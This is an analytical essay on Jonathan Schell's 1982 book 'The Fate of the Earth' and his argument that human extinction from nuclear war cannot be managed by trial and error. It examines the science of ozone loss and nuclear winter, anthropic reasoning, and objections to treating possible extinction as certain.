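# Jonathan Schell on why extinction risk cannot be managed by trial and error

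## What was known about nuclear war and extinction by 1982

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that humanity cannot manage the risk of its own extinction by trial and error. People handle most dangers by acting, observing the harm and correcting course, but nobody would survive extinction to make the correction. Nor can we test in advance, because there is only one Earth. Schell concluded that once we know extinction is possible, we must morally act as though it were certain. He was writing about nuclear war, and his argument starts from scientists' patchy knowledge of its effects in 1982.

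Schell (1943–2014) wrote for *The New Yorker* from 1967 to 1987 and became known for two books of reporting on the American war in Vietnam. From the early 1980s he wrote mainly about nuclear weapons.

*The Fate of the Earth* consists of three essays, which *The New Yorker* printed in February 1982 and Knopf published as a book that April. "A Republic of Insects and Grass" describes what a war fought with the arsenals of the day would do to people, societies and the natural world. In "The Second Death," Schell argues that extinction would mean two separate losses: the lives of everyone now alive and all the generations that would have followed. "The Choice" traces the danger to the system of sovereign states and asks readers to choose between sovereignty and survival. The argument about trial and error comes late in the first essay, after more than seventy pages on bombs, fallout and the atmosphere.

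Other writers had worried about nuclear extinction long before Schell. Van Munster and Sylvest (2021), in *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene*, place his book in a line of anti-nuclear thought from the 1950s and early 1960s that includes the German philosopher Günther Anders, the American critic Lewis Mumford and the sociologist C. Wright Mills. (Anders thought the similarities were too close and backed a charge of plagiarism, but a court cleared Schell.) They see the book's science as new. Mumford had written about fallout, but Schell was among the first to bring to a wide public the research that treats land, sea, air and living things as one connected system, which he called the ecosphere. The book sold widely and gave new energy to the American campaign for a freeze on nuclear arsenals, and the Reagan White House organized a response to it. Scholars of international relations,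 the field for which van Munster and Sylvest write, largely ignored the book.

### The arsenal and the four outcomes

Schell estimated that the world held about fifty thousand nuclear warheads. Together they had the explosive power of about 20 billion tons of TNT (20,000 megatons), or 1.6 million times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He called a full-scale war with these weapons a "holocaust".

Statesmen had long said that a nuclear war might end the world. President Eisenhower wrote in 1956 that the human race must accept that the era of armaments was over "or die", and Henry Kissinger, as Secretary of State, warned in 1974 that mankind might destroy itself. Schell complained that they were vague about what would end, and he separated four outcomes. A war could annihilate the nations that fought it, destroy civilization but leave some people alive, kill every human being, or kill everything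 that lives. He thought these outcomes would presumably call for different political responses.

He had no real doubt that blast, heat and local fallout would destroy the warring nations' societies before any subtler effect came into play, and he thought anyone who spoke of "recovery" was dreaming. If the war covered the Northern Hemisphere, the civilizations of Europe, China, Japan, Russia and the United States would be destroyed too. He found nothing in the geological record to support the fear that a sudden shock could extinguish all life. But he thought nobody could speak with confidence about human extinction, which lies between these outcomes.

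Schell called it "exceedingly unlikely" that nuclear explosions and their radiation would kill every person directly. A one-megaton bomb that explodes in the air flattens or badly damages most buildings within four and a half miles and causes second-degree burns at nine and a half. That is enough to ruin a city, but most of the Earth's surface is not a target. Schell did wonder whether the leaders of two ruined superpowers might fire their remaining missiles at countries such as Mexico, Nigeria or Australia, so that no ideological enemy would inherit the world, but he did not base his argument on this possibility. He thought that if people died out, it would be because the war had left the Earth unfit for them to live on, so he classed extinction as "an ecological peril".

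### What the bombs could do to the ozone layer

Schell knew of three ways thousands of nuclear explosions could harm the whole planet at once: worldwide fallout, dust in the upper atmosphere, and damage to the ozone layer.

Fallout was the oldest fear. Einstein said in 1950 that the hydrogen bomb would bring the radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere, and with it the end of all life, within technical reach. By 1975 the available estimates no longer supported this. A National Academy of Sciences study, the National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*, estimated how a 10,000-megaton war would affect countries far from the explosions. According to Schell's account of the results, fallout would give each person in the Northern Hemisphere about four rems of radiation over twenty to thirty years, and each person in the Southern Hemisphere a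 third of that. An epidemiologist told him that it takes about 150 rems to double the rate of cancer. Cancer deaths would rise by about two per cent. Dust and changes in the ozone might also cool the Earth's surface by a couple of degrees Fahrenheit, which could end wheat-growing in Canada. Either effect would be a disaster in peacetime, but neither would come close to killing everyone.

The serious candidate for a cause of extinction was the loss of ozone. In the stratosphere, which begins about seven miles up, sunlight splits ordinary two-atom oxygen molecules into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules to make ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms. Ozone absorbs most of the harmful ultraviolet light on its way to the ground. It makes up only about three parts per million of the atmosphere, and the amount depends on the balance between the reactions that make it and those that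 break it down. The most important destructive reaction involves nitric oxide, a compound of nitrogen and oxygen. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975), a public summary of the Academy's study, nitric oxide normally accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of all ozone destruction.

A nuclear fireball makes large amounts of nitric oxide because it heats the surrounding air to very high temperatures and the air then cools quickly. The Agency puts the amount at up to 5,000 tons for each megaton of explosive power, so a war of 10,000 megatons could produce 50 million tons. The mushroom cloud carries the gas upward, and with bombs of several megatons nearly the whole cloud ends up in the stratosphere. There the nitric oxide acts as a catalyst, breaking up ozone without being used up itself, so it can keep destroying more.

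The Academy's committee estimated that the stratosphere would then hold between five and fifty times its normal amount of nitric oxide. The Northern Hemisphere, where the committee assumed the bombs would fall, would lose 30 to 70 per cent of its ozone, and the Southern Hemisphere 20 to 40 per cent. Schell adds that recovery could take as long as thirty years, while the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says it would probably take three to ten. The difference matters a great deal for the survival of a species living on stored food.

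The effects of the extra ultraviolet light on living things were even less certain. Schell reports that at a 70 per cent loss of ozone, people outdoors would get incapacitating sunburn in ten minutes and risk snow blindness, a painful loss of sight that lasts several days and to which nobody is immune. People could in principle wear goggles, but animals could not. Frederick Urbach, who had studied the effects of ultraviolet light on laboratory mice, told Schell that injury to the cornea begins somewhere above a 50 per cent loss. His mice developed opaque corneas after repeated exposure, and he expected the same in wild mammals, birds and insects. Blind insects would not pollinate plants, and the light itself would kill or severely scald some crops, including tomatoes, beans, peas and onions.

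The sea worried Schell perhaps even more, because single-celled organisms near the surface support everything above them in the food chain. In one experiment, the radiation biologist D. Stuart Nachtwey and his colleagues studied one such organism, an alga that dives when the sun comes out from behind a cloud. It normally gets deep enough in time to survive the ultraviolet light, but with 16 per cent less ozone overhead, the light kills it on the way down.

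The proposed chain of causes runs from the fireball through nitric oxide, ozone loss and ultraviolet light to crops, insects and plankton, and then to human food. There was some evidence for each link, but nobody had shown that the whole chain would kill every human being, and the first links were already disputed when Schell wrote. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment, whose report *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) was one of his sources, described two changes since 1975. New work on the chemistry suggested that heavy ozone loss would require a thousand or more explosions of well over one megaton each, or possibly explosions at high altitude. Both superpowers were also replacing their largest warheads with clusters of smaller ones. The Office thought serious depletion was less likely than it had seemed, though by no means impossible, and expected the theory to change again.

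Schell asked Michael McElroy, a Harvard physicist who studied the atmosphere, about the doubt over the chemistry. McElroy said that estimates of the harm from nitrogen oxides had fallen after 1975 and risen again since about 1977. Nobody had redone the calculation for a nuclear war, but he guessed that the old figures "would not be far off". His guess covered only the chemistry, not the size of the warheads. Schell's own totals weaken his case on that point, because 20,000 megatons spread over 50,000 warheads is an average of only 0.4 megatons each. The arsenal could still have included many large bombs, so this average does not refute the Academy's figures, but it suggests that a real war in 1982 would have sent less nitric oxide to the altitudes that matter than the same megatonnage in bigger bombs.

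### A history of surprises

Schell's argument did not depend on any single estimate of the effects of nuclear war. He distrusted all such estimates because scientists had repeatedly discovered major effects of nuclear weapons by accident. His list begins with the discovery that the nucleus could be split, followed by fallout. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, and radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on American servicemen at weather stations supposedly a safe distance away. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the designers expected a yield of about 8 megatons and got 15. Ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat some 90 miles downwind, and the test contaminated 7,000 square miles of ocean.

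The next surprise on Schell's list was the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude explosion that sends a voltage surge through power lines, antennas and other conductors. By 1977 American civil defence officials thought that a single weapon above Omaha, Nebraska, could damage electronic circuits throughout the continental United States.

Scientists recognized the threat to the ozone layer last. Around 1970 they began to worry that supersonic airliners, which fly in the stratosphere and emit oxides of nitrogen, would thin the layer. Two physicists at Columbia University, Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman, realized that they could check this against past nuclear tests, which had also put nitric oxide into the stratosphere. They looked for a drop in ozone after the tests and got no clear answer. But the work led them to ask what a nuclear war would do, other scientists took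 up the question, and the Academy's study followed in 1975. Researchers had thus found possibly the gravest global danger of the nuclear age thirty years into it, while studying passenger aircraft. Schell saw no reason to suppose that this would be the last such discovery, and in 1983 scientists proposed the hypothesis of nuclear winter.

Government officials had reached much the same conclusion before Schell. Fred Iklé, who directed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote in his foreword to the agency's 1975 summary that knowledge of nuclear war was mostly theory, "fortunately untested by the usual processes of trial and error".

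The record is less one-sided than Schell's list suggests, because research had also ruled out or reduced some of the feared dangers. The Agency dismissed as far-fetched the old idea that worldwide fallout would wipe out all life, and by 1979 the ozone threat also appeared smaller, at least for a while. A history of surprises is good evidence that the estimates were unreliable, but much weaker evidence that they understated the danger. Schell's argument required only that the estimates be unreliable, and that point has held up well. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the National Academies again found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage between the explosions and their consequences.

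### Neither certain nor excluded

Readers disagreed about whether the Academy's study showed that humanity would survive a nuclear war. When the report was released in October 1975, the Academy's president, Philip Handler, wrote in a covering letter that the main question had been whether the biosphere and *Homo sapiens* would survive, and that the answer was yes. The Federation of American Scientists (1975), an arms control campaign group, protested in its newsletter that the study had reached no such conclusion and that no study could be sure of it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had paid for the work, quickly distanced itself from Handler and said that the report showed the "magnitude of our ignorance".

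The Office of Technology Assessment summarized the Academy's findings in a section of *The Effects of Nuclear War* headed "Incalculable Effects". It said that a large war might do irreversible harm to the environment, but that scientists did not understand the processes well enough to estimate the probability or size of the harm. Irreversible harm is far short of extinction. Schell went further than his sources by naming extinction as a possible result. He got there by adding up the effects, allowing for interactions that nobody could predict, and assuming that the list was incomplete.

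Schell claimed only that extinction was possible. He wrote that it would be "a misrepresentation" either to call it certain or to rule it out. The war might never happen. If it did, the two sides might not use all their weapons. If they used them all, the global effects might be moderate, and if the effects were extreme, the ecosphere might still withstand them. Extinction requires all of these steps to go badly, so its probability is the product of the probabilities that each step goes badly, given that the earlier ones have. Schell did not estimate these probabilities numerically. He granted that these uncertainties gave substantial reasons for thinking extinction unlikely in a full-scale nuclear war. The social scientist Brian Martin accused him of forgetting this concession elsewhere in the book.

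## Why extinction cannot be tested beforehand or learned from afterwards

Schell expected scientists to keep learning about the effects of nuclear war, but he thought they could never settle whether such a war would kill everyone. He gives two reasons, about sixty pages apart in the book. Nobody can run the experiment that would answer the question, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to learn from it. Both reasons rest on the fact that we live on the planet at risk, which makes them easy to confuse. They are separate claims, though, and the one about experiments is weaker.

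Schell thought nuclear war could be neither tested beforehand nor learned from afterwards. Some dangers have only one of these features. A large enough asteroid would give us no second chance, but astronomers can find it and calculate its path in advance. The gases once used in spray cans could not be tested on another Earth first, but they damaged the ozone layer slowly, people lived through it, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production.

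### One Earth

According to Schell, scientists treat a theory as knowledge only when experiment, or at least observation, has confirmed it. To find out by experiment how much nuclear war the Earth can withstand, they would need other Earths to destroy. Medical researchers who may not risk harming people can use laboratory animals, but there is no such substitute for the Earth, because we know of no other planet with life on it. Scientists can experiment on small parts of the world, but Schell objects that these experiments always leave out the ecosphere as a whole, where a change in one part spreads to the others in ways nobody can fully trace.

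The biologist Lewis Thomas had compared the Earth to a single cell. Schell liked the comparison but pointed out that biologists can often predict what a cell will do because they have watched vast numbers of others built from the same genetic instructions, while they have no other Earths to observe. Schell compared predicting how much the Earth can tolerate to having to "deduce the whole of medicine by observing one human being".

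Schell summed up this limit as an "opposite but related uncertainty principle". Under Werner Heisenberg's original principle of 1927, the more precisely a physicist fixes a particle's position, the less precisely she can know its momentum. Schell used the popular explanation that measuring a particle disturbs it. In his version, the experiment disturbs the observers and may kill them. He said that this applied to extinction by nuclear arms "or by any other means".

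The comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes Schell's limit sound stricter than it is. Heisenberg's principle sets a numerical limit on how precise any method of measurement can be. Schell's limit has no number and rules out only one method, causing the event and seeing what happens. Even that experiment could give an answer if people survived it, because they would know that a war of that size was not enough to kill everyone. This is consistent with Schell's correct claim that no human being would ever be able to say how many megatons it takes to exterminate us.

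### No witness

In the second essay, Schell argues that nobody can learn from extinction afterwards, because it can happen only once, so nobody has ever seen it and nobody ever will. He compares it with other events that had no precedent. When the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville studied democracy in the 1830s, he complained that the past no longer threw any light on the future, but he could still go to America and observe democracy there. The Nazi murder of the Jews was so monstrous that people might have refused to believe it, but the testimony of witnesses forces us to. The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described what nuclear weapons do to a city, but Schell thought that even their accounts covered only a tiny part of a full-scale nuclear war and did not address extinction at all. He agreed with the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn that "everyone is a theorist" in this field.

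Survivors are needed to respond to a catastrophe as well as to learn from it. After a crime or a disaster, people mourn the dead, punish or forgive those responsible, and change the rules. Schell borrowed the term "radical evil" from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, and suggested that it fits crimes that also destroy the community that could have responded to them. He considered genocide the closest thing in history to a forerunner of extinction, because it kills most of the people who would have mourned the victims or brought the killers to justice. Extinction would leave no one to respond, so we must respond before it happens.

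The claim that nobody could learn from extinction is true by definition, so no later discovery in climate science could refute it. For the same reason, it applies only to extinction. If a war killed billions of people but left some alive, the survivors could learn a great deal. The claim also does not show how probable extinction is.

The behavioural psychologist John Nevin, who also reviewed Schell's book, saw a further difficulty in how people learn. A warning normally gains force because the thing it warns of has sometimes followed. In *On behavior analysis and nuclear extinction*, Nevin argued that warnings of extinction cannot gain force this way because nobody can experience the event. People tend to avoid such warnings or sink into helplessness. Instead of relying on the distant threat, he proposed building habits, such as political campaigning, that bring immediate rewards. He may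 have underrated how far people can act on reasoning alone, since governments have funded searches for dangerous asteroids although no living person has seen a large one hit. But his argument helps explain why a danger that can be understood only in theory gets so little attention.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can tell us

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose that each of the 81 years since then carried the same probability *p* of nuclear war, whatever happened in the years before. The probability of 81 years without one is then (1 − *p*)^81, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.6 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only annual risks higher than that.

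At the limit of 3.6 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within the next fifty years would be about 84 per cent. An annual risk of 1 per cent also fits the record, since it would produce 81 years without a nuclear war 44 per cent of the time. The assumption of a constant risk is crude, because the danger was surely greater during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years.

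Even knowing *p* exactly would not answer Schell's question, because extinction also requires that the war kill everyone. The years since 1945 give us 81 trials of whether war breaks out, but none of whether anyone would survive a full-scale war.

It is hard to estimate the risk of extinction directly from the fact that it has not happened, because people looking back over their own history will never find their extinction in it, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), a paper prompted partly by fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, calls this an observation selection effect. It proposes a way to put an upper limit on how often cosmic disasters occur that avoids this problem, but the method works only for disasters unrelated to human activity, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk from weapons.

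Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the effect also distorts estimates of natural risks. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by looking at how often such events have happened. If some of these events would have prevented observers from existing, those estimates will be too low.

If a catastrophe struck 100 of 1,000 planets like ours and wiped out the inhabitants of 90, observers would remain on 910 planets. Those on only 10 of the 910, about 1 per cent, would find the catastrophe in their past, although the true rate was 10 per cent. The gap between the observed rate and the true rate grows with the deadliness of the catastrophe. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out a simple model of this kind and adds that our own past may be a special case. It argues that only an asteroid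 within a narrow range of sizes could have caused the mass extinction that opened the way for human beings.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that nobody could discover in their own past a catastrophe that had permanently wiped out life, but he denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent a year, about 2 worlds in 10,000 would last 81 years. If it were 1 per cent, about 4,400 would. The survivors would see the same clean record in either case, which is the basis of the argument for a bias. But anyone's chance of being among the survivors is more than two thousand times greater if the risk is 1 per cent. If survivors may count their own existence as evidence, the bias disappears, and they should favour the lower risk just as they would with an ordinary record.

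Whether they may do so is a hard question in probability theory, but the answer makes little difference here. If Thomas is right, 81 years of survival are evidence against an annual extinction risk above 3.6 per cent, but they are compatible with a risk of 1 per cent, which would still be appalling. If Ćirković and his co-authors are right, we can learn even less from our survival.

### Nuclear winter

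The history of research on nuclear winter is the best test of Schell's claim about experiments. He cited the Academy's 1975 study as estimating a couple of degrees Fahrenheit of cooling; dust and smoke accounted for only about one degree of this. He also reported the Academy's warnings that no adequate climate models existed and that it could not rule out "dramatic" changes.

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and their colleagues published a far larger estimate. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), a history of the dispute, describes the results as twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer, a drop of nearly 40 degrees where a summer day normally reaches 70°F. The main cause would be smoke from burning cities. Large fires would carry soot high into the atmosphere, where it would absorb sunlight and warm the air around it. The warm air would keep the soot aloft, possibly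 for years, while the ground turned dark and cold.

Schell was right that small experiments could miss an effect like this. The nuclear powers tested their bombs over deserts, coral islands and other remote places, where there were no cities to burn. Hiroshima and Nagasaki did burn, but two cities could not produce enough smoke to darken a hemisphere. Scientists still found the effect without a war, by putting what they knew about fires, soot and sunlight into a model. It was the kind of surprise Schell had told his readers to expect.

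After scientists found that nuclear war could cool the climate, they disagreed about how much. Larger studies later in the 1980s moderated the most extreme forecasts but still found that a superpower war would cause catastrophic cooling. The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, did not directly deny that the climate might cool, but he argued that it was too uncertain to know. The debate faded when the Cold War ended. When university and civilian government scientists returned to the subject in 2007, they calculated that even with smaller arsenals, a war between the United States and Russia could cool the Earth at least as much as the coldest part of the last Ice Age. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories, who resumed research around 2017, think such severe effects unlikely.

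Ross suspects that institutional interests have shaped the laboratories' position, since a severe nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal and so undermine one purpose of the weapons they design. Even if that is true, we still don't know whose calculations are right. The main scientific disagreement is over how high the soot would rise. Rain and other processes clear it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay in the stratosphere for years. According to Ross, the published studies largely agree that if enough soot got that high, the whole planet would cool substantially.

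The National Academies left the matter unsettled in 2025. Their committee ran no models of its own and excluded radioactive fallout, as its terms of reference required. It found uncertainties at each stage, from the choice of targets to harvests and trade, and these add to one another. Many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer match the world's stockpiles. The committee's four scenarios range from one warhead to 2,000. The committee recommended that different teams run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do, to find out where the results differ and why.

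Even the threat to the ozone layer has changed since Schell wrote. By 1979, the move to smaller warheads had made heavy ozone loss look less likely. The National Academies now list smoke as another cause of ozone loss, and the amount of smoke depends on what burns as well as on the size of the bombs. In *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, Le Page (2026) reports that Zhihong Zhuo and her colleagues at the University of Quebec in Montreal used a model to compare nuclear wars. They found that a relatively small war in the tropics could damage the ozone layer at least as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

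The next major assessment will come from the United Nations, which last carried out such a study in 1988. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a panel of 21 scientists who will report to the General Assembly in 2027. They are to cover the climate, radiation, farming, public health and the economy, over periods from days to decades. In November 2026, *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, from Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with weapons, described the panel's work as still under way.

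More than forty years of modelling have therefore identified a serious new danger but produced no agreed estimate of it. Schell would put this down to the lack of a second Earth, but scientists also lack data that they could collect without a war. Brian Toon, a member of the 1983 team, gave a lecture at Stanford University in October 2026, and CISAC's announcement of it, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), names several things they could measure. Satellites can now map the size and type of buildings, which would show how much there is to burn. Aircraft have collected new data on wildfire smoke, which could help show how high soot rises, but nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

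The Earth's past also provides evidence. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago had physical effects similar to those predicted for a nuclear war, but more extreme, and about 75 per cent of known species died out. This weakens Schell's claim that the Earth belongs to no class from which we can generalize, since we can compare it with itself at other times. Schell did this himself when he used the geological record to judge whether a sudden shock could end all life. The comparison is loose, though, and cannot show how many people would find food after a nuclear war. Toon says only that deaths could approach the population of the planet.

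Schell wrote that our lack of experience of large-scale nuclear destruction was not due to neglect. That is true of the war itself, which nobody could responsibly try out, but the smaller measurements have been neglected. According to the announcement of Toon's lecture, no US federal agency has set up a research programme on these questions in the past forty years.

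## Why Schell treated possible extinction as certain, and the objections

Nobody can find out in advance how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone, but governments still have to decide what to do with their weapons. Schell proposed a moral rule to take the place of the missing probability. He sets it out in one long paragraph near the end of his first essay. The argument has five steps:

1. A full-scale nuclear war could cause human extinction.
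2. Extinction would end every human purpose, so the risk of it differs in kind from all other risks.
3. The stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so even a small chance of extinction counts as an infinite loss.
4. If we lose, neither we nor anyone else will get another chance.
5. We therefore have no right to gamble, and must act as though we knew that using nuclear weapons would end our species.

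Schell asks us to assume only that a nuclear war, if it came, would kill everyone. He does not ask us here to treat the war itself as certain, and he still held that extinction was only possible.

### Why the stake seemed infinite

Schell imagined two catastrophes to separate the two losses that extinction would bring. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and their descendants may eventually repopulate the Earth. In the second, a substance in the environment sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone dying early. A nuclear war that killed everyone would combine the mass death of the first case with the lost future of the second. Schell thought the lost future was in a sense the larger loss, and wrote of an "infinite number of possible people" who might never live.

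Schell admitted that this loss is puzzling because it seems to happen to nobody, since the living would be dead and the unborn would never exist to miss their chance. Apart from the number of future lives lost, he also argued that things have worth only because there are people to value them, so no human good can be worth more than humanity's survival. He wrote that sacrificing the species for liberty would be like burning down a house to redecorate the living room.

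This is a good argument against ever choosing extinction, but a weaker one against ever risking it. A person has to be alive to pursue any purpose, yet she can reasonably risk her life by crossing a road. Schell could answer that her family and the causes she cares about would outlast her, while nothing human would outlast extinction. That is a reason to give extinction far more weight than one death, but the size of the risk still matters.

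The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had reached almost the same rule three years earlier. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people may gamble with what is theirs, and that a statesman may even stake his nation's existence to avert a terrible evil, but that nobody may stake the existence of humanity. In decisions about catastrophes on the largest scale, he wanted us to treat a doubtful but possible disaster as certain, reversing Descartes's resolution to treat whatever he could doubt as false. Jonas based his rule on an unconditional duty to ensure that there are human beings in the future, not on multiplying probabilities by losses.

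Another German philosopher, Karl Jaspers, had taken the opposite view in 1958, writing that all life could be risked for the sake of a life worth living. Schell replied that Jaspers had misapplied a principle of self-sacrifice. Socrates could give up his own life for his beliefs, but a government that risks extinction for its beliefs also risks everyone else's life, including the lives of future people it cannot consult.

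### Two policies and an infinite loss

Suppose a government must choose between policy A, which carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and policy B, which carries a 0.1 per cent risk but is otherwise equally good. B is plainly better, and any sensible rule should rank it higher. One common method is to compare expected losses, calculated by multiplying the size of each loss by its probability.

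| How we count the loss | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite stake | infinite | infinite |
| 8 billion living people, extinction treated as certain | 8 billion lives | 8 billion lives |
| 8 billion living people, actual probabilities | 80 million lives | 8 million lives |
| 100 million billion future people, actual probabilities | 1 million billion lives | 100,000 billion lives |

If the stake is infinite, the two policies are equally bad, because one-hundredth and one-thousandth of infinity are both infinite. Treating both risks as certain also makes the policies equally bad. Schell meant his third step to show how seriously we should take a small risk, but it removes any reason to prefer a smaller one.

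The last row assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with 8 billion people who each live for eighty. The total number of lives is enormous but finite, so A is still ten times worse than B. Even if we ignore future people, choosing B saves 72 million expected lives. A government that counted only those lives would still have an overwhelming reason to reduce the risk.

Schell's exact wording partly avoids this objection. Suppose that policy A's 1 per cent risk of extinction comes from a 10 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance that the war would kill everyone, while policy B cuts the chance of war to 1 per cent. If we treat only the chance that a war would kill everyone as certain, the risks become 10 per cent and 1 per cent, and B is better. But his argument about infinity applies just as well to the chance of war, so he has no principled reason to treat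 only one of the two probabilities as certain. On the narrow version, a policy that makes war less deadly without making it less likely also counts for nothing, unless it removes the possibility of extinction completely.

A simpler repair is to minimize the chance of extinction first, and to consider everything else only when two policies tie. This gives the right answer for A and B, but it fails for a policy C that lowers the risk from 0.1 per cent to 0.0999999 per cent and causes a billion deaths. The reduction is one in a billion, which comes to eight expected lives if we count living people, or 100 million if we count all the future people in the table. Either way, C would kill far more people than it would be expected to save, yet we would have to choose it. A billion lives would also depend on the seventh decimal place of the risk estimate, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

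Judging risks by expected loss also has weaknesses. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) argued that formal methods of maximizing utility can lead people to accept catastrophes they could have avoided quite cheaply. They thought other theories of choice, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, allowed for more caution. So there is a respectable case for giving catastrophes extra weight, but risks can still be compared with one another when this is done.

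### What we may not do to prevent extinction

Schell would have rejected policy C. He wrote that nothing in the teachings of Socrates or Christ, his two models of ethical conduct, would justify committing crimes to prevent extinction. He saw that human survival could become an excuse for almost anything, and he thought this had begun in the 1970s. The Soviet authorities denounced their critics as "wreckers of détente", while President Nixon invited Americans to accept his violations of the Constitution as a minor sacrifice for peace. A movement against extinction, Schell wrote, would have to keep the ordinary rules of decent politics, because once it broke one rule for the sake of survival, it would end up breaking them all.

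He also thought the danger was no reason to neglect other causes. He thought the United States should take strong measures against Soviet-sponsored repression in Poland without breaking off its disarmament talks with Moscow.

These limits do not fit the argument about infinity. Schell called repression a far smaller peril than extinction because every political system eventually declines, while extinction is permanent. Anyone who takes the infinite stake literally could use that comparison to defend any repression that reduced the risk at all. His limits make more sense if we read the rule as Jonas might have, as a ban on gambling with humanity's existence. Such a ban forbids governments from creating the danger, but it does not justify every measure that would reduce it. The ban works well when one of the options is safe.

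### Deterrence and the risks of disarming

Schell's main target was nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's society in return. He credited its supporters with understanding that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he agreed that the policy offered some stability. During the Cuban missile crisis, he noted, leaders on both sides behaved as though any false step would set off a machine that destroyed the world. That attitude, which is close to the one he recommended, made them careful. It suggests that people can treat extinction as the certain result of war and still think deterrence works, because the threat is so frightening.

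He had two main objections. The first was that the policy contradicts itself, since we cannot intend both to destroy our species and to save it. The contradiction would become clear after an attack, when the surviving leaders would have missiles but no country left to defend, and firing them might finish destroying the ecosphere. Strategists had noticed that the leaders would then have no motive to retaliate, but Schell was appalled by two of their suggestions. Herman Kahn suggested that a government might commit itself to acting irrationally, and Thomas Schelling suggested leaving part of the decision to chance.

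The second objection was that governments keep nuclear weapons to protect national interests as well as to prevent nuclear war. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter declared that the United States would repel any attempt to control the Persian Gulf "by any means necessary". A leaked Defense Department study soon showed that these means could include nuclear weapons. Schell asked whether Carter, a dedicated Christian, would really have risked extinction to hold on to Middle Eastern oil.

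The American philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the best answer to the charge of contradiction. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The nation knows that retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that forming the intention could still be right, because the nation intends to retaliate only if attacked, and if the intention deters the attack, nobody carries it out. A government can therefore intend to retaliate if attacked while hoping that it never has to.

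But Kavka found a second paradox that supports Schell. A rational and moral leader who knows there are conclusive reasons against retaliating cannot sincerely intend to do it without first becoming less rational or less moral. Kavka thought such situations were probably rare, because a bluff would often be enough. His answer removes the logical contradiction but doesn't solve Schell's problem that a leader would have no motive to retaliate.

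The harder objection concerns Schell's alternative, which was for all countries to give up both nuclear and conventional weapons and settle their disputes through new political institutions. He left the design of those institutions to others, and made his own proposal for full nuclear disarmament only later, in *The Abolition*. Stanford University Press reissued it with the earlier book as *The Fate of the Earth and The Abolition* (2000).

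Schell called the change "truly perilous" and accepted that people in a disarmed world would still know how to build the bombs. Countries might rebuild their arsenals within months, and one that was losing a conventional war would have a strong motive to do so. Extinction would therefore remain possible after disarmament, so if we must treat every possible extinction as certain, we have to condemn the disarmed world along with the armed one. Jonas's ban has the same problem, because every available choice puts humanity's existence at some risk. To prefer disarmament, we have to think that it makes extinction less likely.

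Kavka had considered a version of this choice in 1980, in which one superpower decides whether to give up deterrence on its own. Keeping deterrence risked nuclear war, while giving it up risked domination by the rival, which he saw as a lesser disaster but a more likely one. He thought nobody knew the probabilities well enough to calculate expected losses. He also rejected the rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, which ignores how likely that outcome is. His own principle was, roughly, to choose whatever makes a disaster of either kind least likely, and he concluded that deterrence was permissible.

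If deterrence carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war and disarming carried a 20 per cent risk of domination, Kavka's principle would favour deterrence. That seems reasonable only if the two disasters are of broadly similar size. Schell would deny that they are, because people can outlive a tyranny and their descendants can overthrow it. I would agree with Schell if nuclear war meant extinction, but Kavka's case is much stronger if it probably doesn't. So the probability that nuclear war would cause extinction, which the rule excludes, matters a great deal.

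Robert Goodin (1995), in *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, an essay he first published in 1985, tried to avoid comparing probabilities. He thought nobody could estimate the chance that deterrence would fail, because the decades of peace since 1945 were too few, theories of how wars begin conflicted, and people's hunches about risk are poor. Relying on deterrence therefore meant gambling without knowing the odds. He proposed that we sort outcomes into the impossible, the possible and the certain, and try to make nuclear war impossible.

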